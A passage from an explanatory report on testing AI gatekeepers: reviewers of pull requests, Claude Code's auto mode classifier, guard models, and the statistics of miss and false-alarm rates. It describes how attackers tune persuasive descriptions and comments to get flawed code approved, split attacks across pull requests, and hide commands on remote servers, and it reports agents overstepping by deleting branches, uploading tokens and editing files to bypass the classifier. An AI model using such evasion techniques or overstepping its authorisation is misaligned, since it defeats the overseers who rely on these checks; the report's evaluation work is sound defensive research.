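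The benchmark contains no harmless changes, so an agent that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The agents' reasons for rejecting changes provide a partial check on whether they recognized the security problem. The two best agents identified it in more than 80% of cases where code let outsiders inject database commands, and in 30% and 20% of cases involving a common type of memory error. In the memory-error cases, however, the agents often described the programming mistake without mentioning what an attacker could do with it.

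### Refining the story on a private copy

The SEVRA-Bench tests tried each attack once, with a ready-made kind of story. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) first measured how easily a suggestion changes a model's verdict, then let the attacker revise the story.

For that measurement, six models reviewed 247 files with known flaws and 250 repaired files, under five versions of the instructions. One version was neutral, a weak and a strong version suggested that the file had a flaw, and a weak and a strong version suggested that it was safe. The strong suggestion of safety cut the share of flawed files that GPT-4o-mini flagged from 97.2% to 3.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant, with a drop from 95.7% to 88.8%.

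The drop for GPT-4o-mini came mainly from a shift in the model's threshold, since it had little ability to lose. Under neutral instructions it also flagged 96.8% of the repaired files, so its balanced accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing. With the assurance it was about 51%. Shahriar and colleagues found the same pattern in their eight models: context that raised the detection rate raised the false-alarm rate by almost exactly as much. Someone who can write a reassuring sentence into the gatekeeper's input can, in effect, adjust its threshold.

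The false-alarm figures are somewhat too high because some of the repaired files had other flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked 240 of these supposed false alarms by hand and found that a quarter were genuine.

In that experiment the suggestion was part of the instructions, which an attacker normally can't edit. The main experiment used only text that a pull request's author controls. Alexopoulos and colleagues reintroduced 33 known flaws into copies of 20 real projects that use either Claude Code or CodeRabbit, a commercial review tool, to review changes. When the pull requests had bland descriptions, the tools rejected 29 of the 33. A bug in CodeRabbit caused three of the four exceptions, and the researchers reported it to the company.

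Simple templates, such as a statement that an expert had written the code, did not help the attacker. Only one of 264 attempts got an approval where the bland version had failed, and the reviewer rejected that one in all five repeat reviews. Claims of expertise sometimes raised suspicion. One Claude Code review included the remark that security engineers would not need to state their credentials in code comments.

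Descriptions that a language model tailored to each change were far more successful, and 15 of the 33 attacks passed review at the first attempt. For the rest, the attacker submitted the change to a private copy of the reviewer and had the model revise the description to answer the objections. This raised the total to 32 of 33, at an average cost of less than $2 a round. All 17 attacks on Claude Code succeeded within four revisions. In the one attack that failed, CodeRabbit recognised the flaw from a single conspicuous command, whatever the description said.

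The approvals were fairly stable. In repeat reviews of the changes that had passed, Claude Code approved them again 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%. A project under attack would see only the final version, not the rejected drafts. Both reviewers are commercially available and many projects publish their review settings, so it is realistic to assume that an attacker has a private copy of the reviewer.

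### Removing the text, and what the reviewer loses

Alexopoulos and colleagues then took the pull requests that had passed, removed some or all of the persuasive text, and reran the reviews. Removing the description alone restored a rejection in only 16 of the 32 cases. The commit messages and code comments contained the same arguments.

| Text removed | Attacks that Claude Code did not reject (of 17) | Attacks that CodeRabbit did not reject (of 16) |
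|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 15 |
| Description | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
| Description and code comments | 1 | 4 |
| All of these | 1 | 3 |

The four attacks in the last row are the same ones that passed with a bland description, so removing all three channels cancelled the persuasion's entire effect. An operator who removes only the most obvious channel may get much less protection than expected.

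Comments did extra damage with CodeRabbit because of how it verified claims. In one case it searched the code for a function that makes web output safe. The program never called that function, but the attacker had mentioned it in a comment, so the search found a match and CodeRabbit dropped its objection. A check that reads text the attacker wrote is not independent of the attacker. This one could have ignored comments and looked only at what the program executes.

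These results probably overstate how well removal works. The attacker had refined the text against a reviewer that read it. An attacker who expected the text to be removed would work on disguising the code instead. The researchers also tested removal only on attacks, so they did not measure how many additional harmless changes a reviewer would block without an explanation.

Removing the description is likely to cause some loss, because a reviewer needs to know what a change is for to notice that the code does something else. Claude Code rejected one change because the pull request claimed to add a protection while the code removed it. Opus 4.7 explicitly described the pull request as a manipulation attempt in about a quarter of its SEVRA-Bench reviews. Without the description, the reviewer also can't tell a deliberate change in behaviour from a mistake.

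*ALIBI* (2026), which studies misleading code comments, argues against deleting all comments because earlier work found that they improve the detection of flaws. It proposes first reviewing the code without comments in a separate step, then letting a later step overturn that verdict only if it finds a real mistake in the reasoning. It also suggests having a second model delete any comment that can't be confirmed from the code, though that model would itself be reading the attacker's text.

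A stricter arrangement lets the author's text count only against the change. One review sees the code alone, a second sees everything, and the change passes only if both approve. A suspicious description can then block code that passed the first review, but no description, however persuasive, can get code approved after it fails that review. This causes more false alarms, mostly on harmless changes that look dangerous without an explanation. The operator could send those to a person.

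An operator who cuts the author's text may also want to give the reviewer more of the project's existing code. Chen and colleagues tested CodeRabbit on 31 vulnerable pull requests. It identified the real flaw in 16 of the 24 cases where the evidence was in the changed files, and in none of the 7 where it was elsewhere. Their own reviewer, PRGuard, uses ordinary software to collect related code from the rest of the project before any model assesses the change. With a DeepSeek model, it identified 22 of the 31 flaws. This comparison may favour PRGuard, because an earlier run of PRGuard had discovered 12 of the 31 flaws.

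CodeRabbit blocked 24 of the 31 changes and PRGuard blocked 22, but in 8 of CodeRabbit's blocks it had not found the real flaw. Such a block protects the project only briefly, because the author can fix the problem that CodeRabbit named, leave the real flaw in place and submit again.

### Channels that the operator trusts

Text from a trusted person can also shift a gatekeeper's errors, even without an attack. A gatekeeper for an AI agent usually reads the user's request to judge whether the agent's next action fits it. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested whether the language of that request affects the verdict. They took 1,220 recorded agent steps, 352 of them unsafe, and translated only the request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. Any change of verdict therefore had to come from the translation or from random variation,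 which they measured separately.

Across 19 gatekeepers, whether misses or false alarms increased tended to depend on the model's size, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Models with 12 billion parameters or more did not miss significantly more attacks in any language, but several blocked more harmless actions. For example, the false-alarm rate of one 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model rose from about 34% to 39% with requests in Amharic. Every significant rise in the miss rate came from a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The worst case was a 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model, whose miss rate rose from 46% to 53% in Amharic. Error rates barely changed for Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the two most accurate gatekeepers, although Claude was not tested in Swahili or Amharic.

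Models built specifically to judge agents' actions were the least stable. ShieldAgent, one such model, changed 12% of its verdicts when requests were translated into Swahili. Its errors did not increase overall, because it had blocked 44% of harmless actions in English and blocked fewer of them after translation. Rewording the requests in English had a smaller effect than translation on every gatekeeper that translation affected.

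Most of these average shifts are only a few percentage points, but they are concentrated in a few long requests. Translating a single request about hotels in Paris into Turkish raised the share of the agent's actions that one gatekeeper blocked from 12% to 92%. An operator with users in several countries should therefore measure both error rates in each language, using long requests as well as short ones. Translating every request into English before the check might help, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not test any remedy.

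In one experiment, withholding the user's request from Gemini 3.8 Flash changed none of its 3,660 verdicts, because the record of the agent's earlier steps already contained the information the model needed. An operator could run the same test on any channel and, if removing it changes no verdicts, drop it with little loss. But the test must include items whose correct verdict depends on that channel, such as commands that are safe only if the user asked for them.

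### What no text review can see

A gatekeeper can judge only the input it receives, and an attacker can keep the harmful part out of view, for example by spreading an attack over several pull requests. *PRWeaver* (2026) tested this with reviewers that judged each pull request separately. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, detected 79% of the attacks when the parts arrived one after another and 66% when 16 genuine, harmless pull requests came in between.

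An attacker can also keep the harmful content outside the project. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme. 0DIN prepared a software project whose files looked ordinary and asked Claude Code to get it running. The agent followed the project's setup instructions. One step fetched text from a server that the attacker controlled and ran it as a command, which the agent never saw. The command gave the attacker the same access to the computer as the developer.

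Hall and Engelbrecht conclude that no scanner or human reviewer would catch this. That is true of the command, which the attacker could replace at any time without touching the project. But the project's files contained the step that fetches text and runs it, and a careful reviewer could object to that step without knowing what the server would send. Rejecting every such step would also block many legitimate installers, which download and run code in much the same way. The demonstration covers one project and one agent, so it shows that the attack is possible but doesn't measure how often it succeeds.

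The researchers want agents to show the user everything that a setup command will run, including whatever it downloads. This would help, but a server can send harmless text during the check and different content when the command runs. To guard against that, the operator needs a control that acts when the code runs, such as software that blocks unapproved network connections or refuses any download that differs from the reviewed copy.

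## Measuring ordinary errors before and after deployment

Ordinary errors are the mistakes a gatekeeper makes on items that nobody designed to defeat it. Measuring them requires a set of harmful items and a set of harmless ones. Harmful items are usually scarce, and the ones an operator has collected may not resemble the ones the gatekeeper will miss. Auto mode, the approver in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, is a useful example because Anthropic has published both of its error rates and explained where the test cases came from, and outside researchers have since tested it on other work.

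### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, mainly for programmers who had turned off permission prompts altogether. The company was most concerned about overeager agents, which try to help but do more than the user allowed. In incidents Anthropic had logged, one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository, and another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

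Auto mode sorts the agent's actions into three tiers. Tier 1 covers actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with commands the user has approved in advance. These run without a check, although auto mode suspends any advance approval broad enough to let the agent run any command. Tier 2 covers edits to files inside the project, which also run without a check because the user can review and undo them later. Tier 3 covers everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A classifier judges these actions before they run. At launch, the classifier was the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a long set of written rules.

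The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Claude Code strips out the agent's explanations, since a persuasive one could lead the classifier to approve a bad action. It also strips out tool outputs, such as files and web pages, because an attacker's text would usually arrive that way. As a result, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. On Anthropic's test cases, the classifier did worse when it also read the explanations and outputs. It missed the fewest harmful actions when it read only the agent's actions, but then it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

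The check has a fast stage and a reasoning stage. In the fast stage, the model answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. Any action it passes runs at once. If it flags the action, the same model reads the same input again and reasons before it answers. Claude Code blocks the action only if the model flags it again in this second stage. The agent then receives the refusal with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block.

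### The published error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only what the fast stage flagged, so it can remove blocks but not add them. This means it can reduce false alarms and increase misses, but not the reverse. By these figures, it cancelled about 95% of the false alarms, 11% of the correct blocks on overeager actions and 4% of the correct blocks on data theft. That is a good tradeoff for a tool that people would switch off if it kept interrupting them.

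In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (the pull request), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the project's shared history. The user has not given permission to overwrite anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

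To find this weakness, an operator needs pairs of test cases in which the command is the same but the user authorised it in only one. A test set of obviously dangerous commands would not reveal it. The weakness may also explain why the classifier did better on the synthetic data thefts, since few requests could be mistaken for permission to send secrets to a stranger.

### What 52 cases can support

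Nine misses out of 52 is 17.3%, which is presumably where the 17% comes from. Another 52 actions from the same source would probably have given a different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. For a proportion p measured on n cases, a standard formula by the statistician Edwin Wilson gives the range as

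(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With p = 9/52 and n = 52, the interval runs from about 9% to 30%. For the hypothetical company in the earlier calculations, which lost an average of $34,000 per attack at a 17% miss rate, the average loss could be from $19,000 to $59,000. Its yearly budget of $100,000 would cover five attacks at the low end and fewer than two at the high end.

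The false-alarm rate is much more certain than the miss rate. About 40 false alarms in 10,000 actions gives an interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. Most operators will see the same difference, because ordinary traffic contains many harmless items and hardly any harmful ones.

No whole number of misses out of 52 gives the 6.6% figure for the fast stage, since three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic does not explain the figure, but it may be an average over several runs, because a language model can give different verdicts on the same input. Averaging removes some of the noise from that inconsistency, but if an operator runs 52 actions ten times each, the operator still has evidence about only 52 actions.

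A confidence interval also assumes that the cases are a fair sample, and these may not be. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or it was flagged afterwards, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. If the unnoticed ones are subtler, the classifier probably misses more than 17% of all such actions. Anthropic also used this test set to tune the fast stage and to decide what the classifier should read, and a design chosen for its score on 52 cases will usually score somewhat worse on new ones. Operators outside Anthropic have a further reason for caution, because their users and systems will differ from those at an AI company.

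Anthropic says the set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody has to capture and label it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same difficulty with software that scans records of agents' work. It points out that the precision of a miss rate depends only on the number of labelled harmful cases, and that random sampling finds few of them when harm is rare. Synthetic cases avoid this shortage. With 1,000 of them, the interval for the 5.7% miss rate is only about 4% to 7%, but it applies only to the kinds of theft that the generator produced.

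### The rule of three

A gatekeeper that catches every harmful item in a test may still have a substantial miss rate. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of n catches in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that 95% confidence cannot rule out is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred straight catches show that the miss rate is below about 3%, and a thousand show it is below about 0.3%.

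Under the exact equation, a gatekeeper must catch 299 items in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that its miss rate is below 1%. If it misses one, the test needs 473 items to support the same claim.

| Miss rate to rule out | Items needed with no misses | Items needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.25% | 1,197 | about 1,900 |
| 0.005% | about 59,900 | about 94,900 |

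The last two rows are the invented company's ceilings for ordinary and irreversible losses. Even if the classifier had caught all 52 of auto mode's cases, the result would only have shown a miss rate below about 6%.

The operator has to fix the number of items before the test begins. An operator that restarts the count after every miss and stops at 299 catches in a row will eventually pass a gatekeeper that misses 2% of harmful items.

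The items also have to be independent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which 72 prompt-injection scenarios were run ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. If all the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate for each model below about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are likely to succeed or fail together. If each scenario counts only once, the limit is about 4%.

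This result is very little evidence about the classifier, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With auto mode off, the average success rate was 0.09%. The testers also used fixed attacks that they had developed against an older model, so the result does not measure what an adaptive attacker could do. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, wants more independent confirmation before he accepts that Anthropic has solved the problem.

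The same arithmetic applies to a gatekeeper's consistency. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports that twenty repeated reviews were only enough to show that one model changed its verdict less than about 16% of the time. The rule of three gives a similar bound, 15%, for twenty repeats without a change.

### Results on other kinds of work

An error rate depends on both the gatekeeper and the workload. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode in April on requests with a clear general aim but vague details. They gave the agent 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Each test environment contained things the user had authorised the agent to touch and similar things that belonged to someone else. The researchers used a fixed rule to distinguish the two and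 to judge all 253 of the agent's attempts to change something.

| Actions | Unsafe actions let through | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| 160 that the classifier judged | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| 93 file edits, which skip the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

The file edits show that which actions a gatekeeper checks can matter as much as how accurately it judges them. The test projects kept their records of jobs and stored objects in files. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting an object, it edited the record directly, and auto mode allowed the edit because the file was inside the project. An operator who measured only the classifier would have missed this route. The route matters less in a project whose files are ordinary code that someone will review before using.

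Ji and colleagues say their 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. But two of their four tasks, a vague request to clean up old branches and a request to cancel a job, closely resemble incidents that Anthropic gives as examples of what auto mode should block. Auto mode let through 17 of 22 unsafe actions in the branch task and 17 of 32 in the job task. An operator whose users make vague requests about shared systems should expect far more than 17% of unsafe actions to get through.

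One request often led to several actions, so the researchers calculated their interval by resampling whole requests instead of single actions, which gave 74% to 87%. The correction made little difference here, but it can matter a great deal when a few long sessions supply most of the data. The labels add some uncertainty too. A language model judged the actions, and a person who checked 50 of them disagreed on 6. At that rate, about 30 of the 253 labels would be open to dispute.

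In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode in October with a different agent and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. In one set of 682 tasks, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% with no approver. The comparison is rough because the agent without an approver ran in different surrounding software. The percentages also count all tasks, including many in which the agent never attempted anything harmful, so they are not miss rates.

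Their other test hid the harm inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the classifier blocked the command in 3.9% of the safe versions. Wu and colleagues then replaced the classifier with their own approver, which used the same model but ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and gave the model a report of what had changed. Harm fell to 6.9% of the dangerous tasks, and false blocks fell to 2.0% of the safe versions. Most of the misses in this test were therefore due to missing information, and a better model reading the same text might not have prevented them.

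Twins like these are useful in any test set because a gatekeeper that blocks both versions, or passes both, has failed to distinguish real danger from the appearance of danger. When Wu and colleagues withheld the report from their approver, it blocked many more harmful commands than auto mode did, but also 61.8% of the safe twins.

### Why a single error rate is not enough

A gatekeeper can achieve a very low miss rate by blocking nearly everything. *One Word Opens the Gate* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) found one model that did. The paper examines typed decision models, which are small models that read a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option without writing anything. Developers have begun to use them as gatekeepers for agents because they are cheap and their output is easy to process. The paper tested four of them, and two ordinary Qwen language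 models for comparison, on public collections of prompt injections, toxic messages and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). Half the items in each collection were harmless.

A gatekeeper that blocks 30% of items at random has a false-alarm rate of 30% and a miss rate of 70%. The two rates add up to 100% no matter what share it blocks, compared with zero for a perfect gatekeeper. A sum of 100% is the same as a balanced accuracy of 50%.

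| Model | Screening for | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Prompt injection | 0.7% | 100% | 100.7% |
| LAYA-ML | Toxic messages | 9.6% | 96.1% | 105.7% |
| LAYA-TD | Prompt injection | 76.8% | 1.5% | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Jailbreaks | 72.7% | 0.7% | 73.4% |
| RLCD | Prompt injection | 45.8% | 10.8% | 56.6% |

The smaller Qwen model misses fewer than 1% of prompt injections but blocks every harmless message. LAYA-TD has a false-alarm rate of 1.5% but lets through three-quarters of the attacks. A vendor could truthfully advertise either model by quoting only its lower error rate. Azizi and colleagues conclude that all the models performed close to a gate that ignores its input. This slightly understates the performance of the best model, RLCD, which clearly extracted some information from the text. But the sum of the two error rates was above 80%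 in 9 of the 18 combinations of model and task, and none came close to the rate a security check would need.

In the stress test of auto mode, the classifier let through 70.3% of the unsafe actions it judged and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones, so the same sum is 102%. On these deliberately confusing requests, it blocked safe and unsafe actions about equally often. Its true performance is probably somewhat better, because the agent often retried a blocked command and Ji and colleagues counted each retry as another false alarm. Anthropic's own figures add up to about 17%, but the two rates come from different sets of actions. A gatekeeper might easily distinguish those two sets and still struggle to distinguish a safe version of a request from an unsafe one.

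If a gatekeeper produces scores, an operator can fix one error rate and measure the other. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends choosing the threshold from the scores of harmless traffic alone, so that the number of false alarms matches what reviewers can handle. The operator then measures the miss rate at that threshold on harmful examples. Neither rate depends on how common harm is in the test set, unlike F1, the combined score that many benchmarks report. The target false-alarm rate may be unreachable, because language models often give only a few different scores. If, for example, 3% of harmless items receive the highest possible score, any threshold that blocks anything will have a false-alarm rate of at least 3%.

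### Seeded tests

Once a gatekeeper is running, its operator can count the blocks but not the misses. The number of blocks is weak evidence of how well the gatekeeper works unless someone checks whether they were right. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as "evidence it's doing real work". At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, however, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would include a block even if no agent had attempted anything harmful.

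In a seeded test, the operator inserts known harmful items into live traffic and records how many the gatekeeper catches. The operator chooses how many to insert, so the test doesn't depend on how often real harmful cases occur. If, for example, 1 in 10,000 real actions were harmful, it would take about three million actions to get 299 harmful ones, and someone would still have to recognise them, whereas an operator can seed 299 in a few weeks.

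Anthropic used seeds in a study published in August 2026, mainly to compare auto mode with human approval. It hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, a miss rate of 11% with an interval of about 9% to 13%. This is within the range that the 52 real cases allowed, but it does not confirm the 17%, because the typical miss among the real cases involved doubtful consent. A clearly dangerous command unrelated to the user's task raises no such doubt. The interval may also be too narrow if the study used only a few different commands, since a classifier that misses a command once will probably miss it again.

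Seeds are most informative when they travel the same path as real items, because they then also reveal failures outside the model, such as a time-out that lets an item through or an exemption that someone forgot to remove. The operator needs a deterministic control behind the gatekeeper to recognise and stop each seed, so that a miss does no harm. The seeds should not share an obvious feature, such as the same invented server name, or the gatekeeper may catch them by that feature alone. They should cover the kinds of harm the operator cares about, and the operator should measure a separate miss rate for each kind. Developers will also tune the gatekeeper to any seeds they have seen, so the operator must keep some secret and replace old ones.

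### Audits of passed items

Seeds can only represent harms that somebody has thought of. To find the others, people have to examine real items that the gatekeeper passed. When harm is rare, this takes many audits. In the earlier example, with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the gatekeeper passed about 996,000 of a million actions, and 17 of those were harmful. An auditor who picked passed actions at random would examine about 59,000 for each miss found. At five minutes each, that would take nearly 5,000 hours.

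Small audits can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose auditors examine 3,000 passed actions and find none harmful. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 passed actions are harmful. But at this base rate, only about 1 in 10,000 would be harmful even if the gatekeeper caught nothing. To rule out a gatekeeper that misses everything, at the same confidence, auditors would need to examine about 30,000 passed actions and find none harmful.

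Auditors can find misses with fewer audits by concentrating on suspicious items. In auto mode, for instance, they could audit the actions that the fast stage flagged and the reasoning stage then cleared. The same example has about 81,000 of these, including about 10 misses, so auditors would find one miss for every 7,800 audits, more than seven times the rate from picking at random. The remaining 6 or 7 misses would be among the 915,000 actions that the fast stage passed, where finding one takes about 139,000 audits. An operator who never audited those actions would not learn about harms that raise no suspicion.

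*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of audit while keeping the error estimate unbiased. An auditor examines every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold, and a small random share of the rest. Each error found in the random checks is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so if 1% of those decisions are checked, one error counts as about a hundred. The threshold rises sharply after an error in a random check, which sends more decisions to the auditor, and falls slightly after an error in a decision that was below the threshold.

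The researchers prove that this method holds the share of errors that escape the auditor close to any target the operator chooses, even if the confidence scores are poor or the errors follow a hostile pattern. The gap between the actual share and the target is at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / n

where η is the size of the threshold's steps, γ is the spot-check rate and n is the expected number of errors. With a 1% spot-check rate, 1/γ is 100, so the guarantee means little until there have been many hundreds of errors. If the operator counts only misses as errors, even 1,000 of them would take about 59 million actions at the rates above. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak when errors are rare, and offer a different measure for that case. Their method suits a triage filter that makes frequent mistakes better than an approver that faces one harmful action in 10,000.

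Auditing blocked items takes much less work, because most blocks are false alarms and a few hundred will show what causes them. The operator should count failures to reach a verdict separately from other blocks. Claude Code currently denies an action if the server that checks it returns no verdict, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Without a separate count, an outage would look as if the system had suddenly become more cautious.

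### Retesting after a change

Measured error rates apply only to the version of the model, instructions and rules that was tested. Small changes in the wording of the instructions can greatly change both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) measured the effect of telling an AI code auditor to look for whatever the visible tests did not cover. In one experiment, the instruction raised the auditor's catch rate for flawed code by 20.9 percentage points and its false-alarm rate by 8.0 points. In another experiment, on different material, catches rose from 33 to 67 out of 110 and the false-alarm rate rose by 20.7 points.

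Azizi and colleagues found a more serious failure among the typed decision models when they worded the same security policies in several ways. When they stated the condition for blocking as a negative ("the destination host does not end in…"), the miss rate reached 100% on two of the policies. Stating the same rule positively restored some of the gatekeeper's ability to block. Someone editing a policy for readability could therefore disable the check without knowing it.

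Even a change that helps overall can introduce new misses. The AI safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic cases and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. According to Anthropic, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks is better evidence of improvement, since a developer can fix the examples it has been shown. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

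To compare two versions fairly, the operator should run both on the same items and look at the verdicts that changed. If the new version is no better or worse, each change is equally likely to go in either direction. Suppose a revised classifier missed 5 of the 52 overeager actions instead of 9, and the only changes were four new catches. Four changes would all go the same way by chance one time in eight, so this would be weak evidence of improvement. Bringing that chance below 5% would take at least six changes, all in the same direction. With a test set this small, the operator could also easily overlook a revision that made the classifier worse.

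Auto mode has changed since Anthropic measured the 17%. The default classifier is now Claude Sonnet 5, and users can choose a different model. In March the rules blocked the agent from pushing code directly to a project's main branch, as Willison recorded at the time, but the current defaults allow it. Blocking such a push would now count as a false alarm, so the operator has to relabel the test cases after a policy change before rerunning them.

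Companies can change the gatekeeper further. Anthropic lets them describe their trusted systems in ordinary prose and add or replace rules. The classifier also reads the project's own instruction file for the agent. If an administrator replaces the list of blocked actions without including the defaults, the classifier loses its built-in rules against force pushes, production deployments and running downloaded code. Claude Code has one command that prints the rules in effect and another that asks a model to criticise custom rules. Both help catch mistakes, but measuring how the edited rules have changed the miss rate requires a new test on labelled cases.

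## Testing against attackers who adapt

The measurements so far use items that nobody has reworked to get past the gatekeeper being tested. To prepare for an adaptive attacker, the operator needs to estimate the worst-case miss rate.

### The worst case as a maximum

La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, give this rate an exact definition. They study attackers who split a harmful request into pieces that each look innocent, so that a model can judge the latest message only by considering the whole conversation. They call a history unsafe if answering its latest message could lead to harm even if the model refused everything afterwards. The definition is then

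worst-case miss rate = maximum, over all unsafe histories h, of P(the gatekeeper passes h)

The probability P covers only the gatekeeper's own randomness. How often h occurs in normal traffic doesn't matter, because the attacker can produce it on purpose.

An operator who knew the worst-case miss rate could bound the risk of a whole session. Harm requires at least one wrong pass, so over N checks its probability is at most N times that rate. At a rate of 0.1%, an attacker would succeed in at most 5% of sessions with 50 checks. La Malfa and colleagues prove that a low average error gives no such guarantee, using the example of a monitor that passes everything. If one history in a million in the test set is unsafe, the monitor is wrong one time in a million, but an attacker who sends that history succeeds every time.

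Taken literally, the definition is too strict for comparing products. A gatekeeper with no randomness either passes a given history or blocks it, so a single miss puts its worst-case miss rate at 100%. The maximum over all possible texts is probably close to 100% for any language model. In practice, the operator has to restrict the maximum to inputs that an attacker with specified knowledge and effort could find.

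### Why a red team gives only a lower bound

If a red team finds a harmful input that passes 60% of the time, the highest pass rate of any harmful input is at least 60%. If the team finds nothing, the highest rate could still be anything, because the team has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The rule of three doesn't apply here because it assumes that future attacks will come from the same source as the test items.

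La Malfa and colleagues analyse a simplified case that shows how large the search can be. A conversation becomes unsafe once it contains a particular set of pieces, and the tester does not know which set. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 possible pieces, the dangerous set contains 4 of them, and each test conversation has room for 10. There are about 3.9 million possible sets, and one conversation covers at most 210, so ruling out every set takes at least 18,673 tests. Real language has far more possibilities, and nobody has a list of the pieces.

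A low attack success rate can mean that the gatekeeper is strong or that the red team is weak, and the operator cannot tell which from the rate alone.

### Familiar attacks and new ones

Replaying published attacks is the weakest form of red teaming. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guardrail models, which screen messages sent to a chatbot, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The most accurate model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. Both figures include harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. The share of harmful prompts it failed to flag, calculated from the totals, was about 10% for the public prompts and between 64% and 71% for the new ones.

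The model may have seen the public prompts during training, or the new ones may be harder. Young cannot separate these explanations. The labels are also open to dispute. The paper's examples of new prompts that evade detection include a question about which mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access), and many operators would want a chatbot to answer it. The true gap is probably smaller than the figures suggest.

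Young recommends considering two models whose accuracy fell by less than 10 points, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B. But 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful, so a model that blocked everything would have scored 93% on them. The two models were wrong about roughly a third of the harmless prompts in the whole test, compared with about 9% for Qwen3Guard. Their scores may have been steadier partly because they block more readily.

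Nobody adapted Young's prompts to the models under test, and researchers still publish comparisons without adaptive attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which compares prompt-injection detectors, excludes adaptive attackers and uses an attacker who receives no feedback.

### What attackers learn from failed attempts

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which language models attack other language models. In one, the defending model decides whether to accept a research paper, and in another it must keep a password secret. The attacker controls one designated part of the input, sees the defender's replies and the scorer's feedback, and has up to 15 rounds. The defender starts each round with no memory of the earlier ones.

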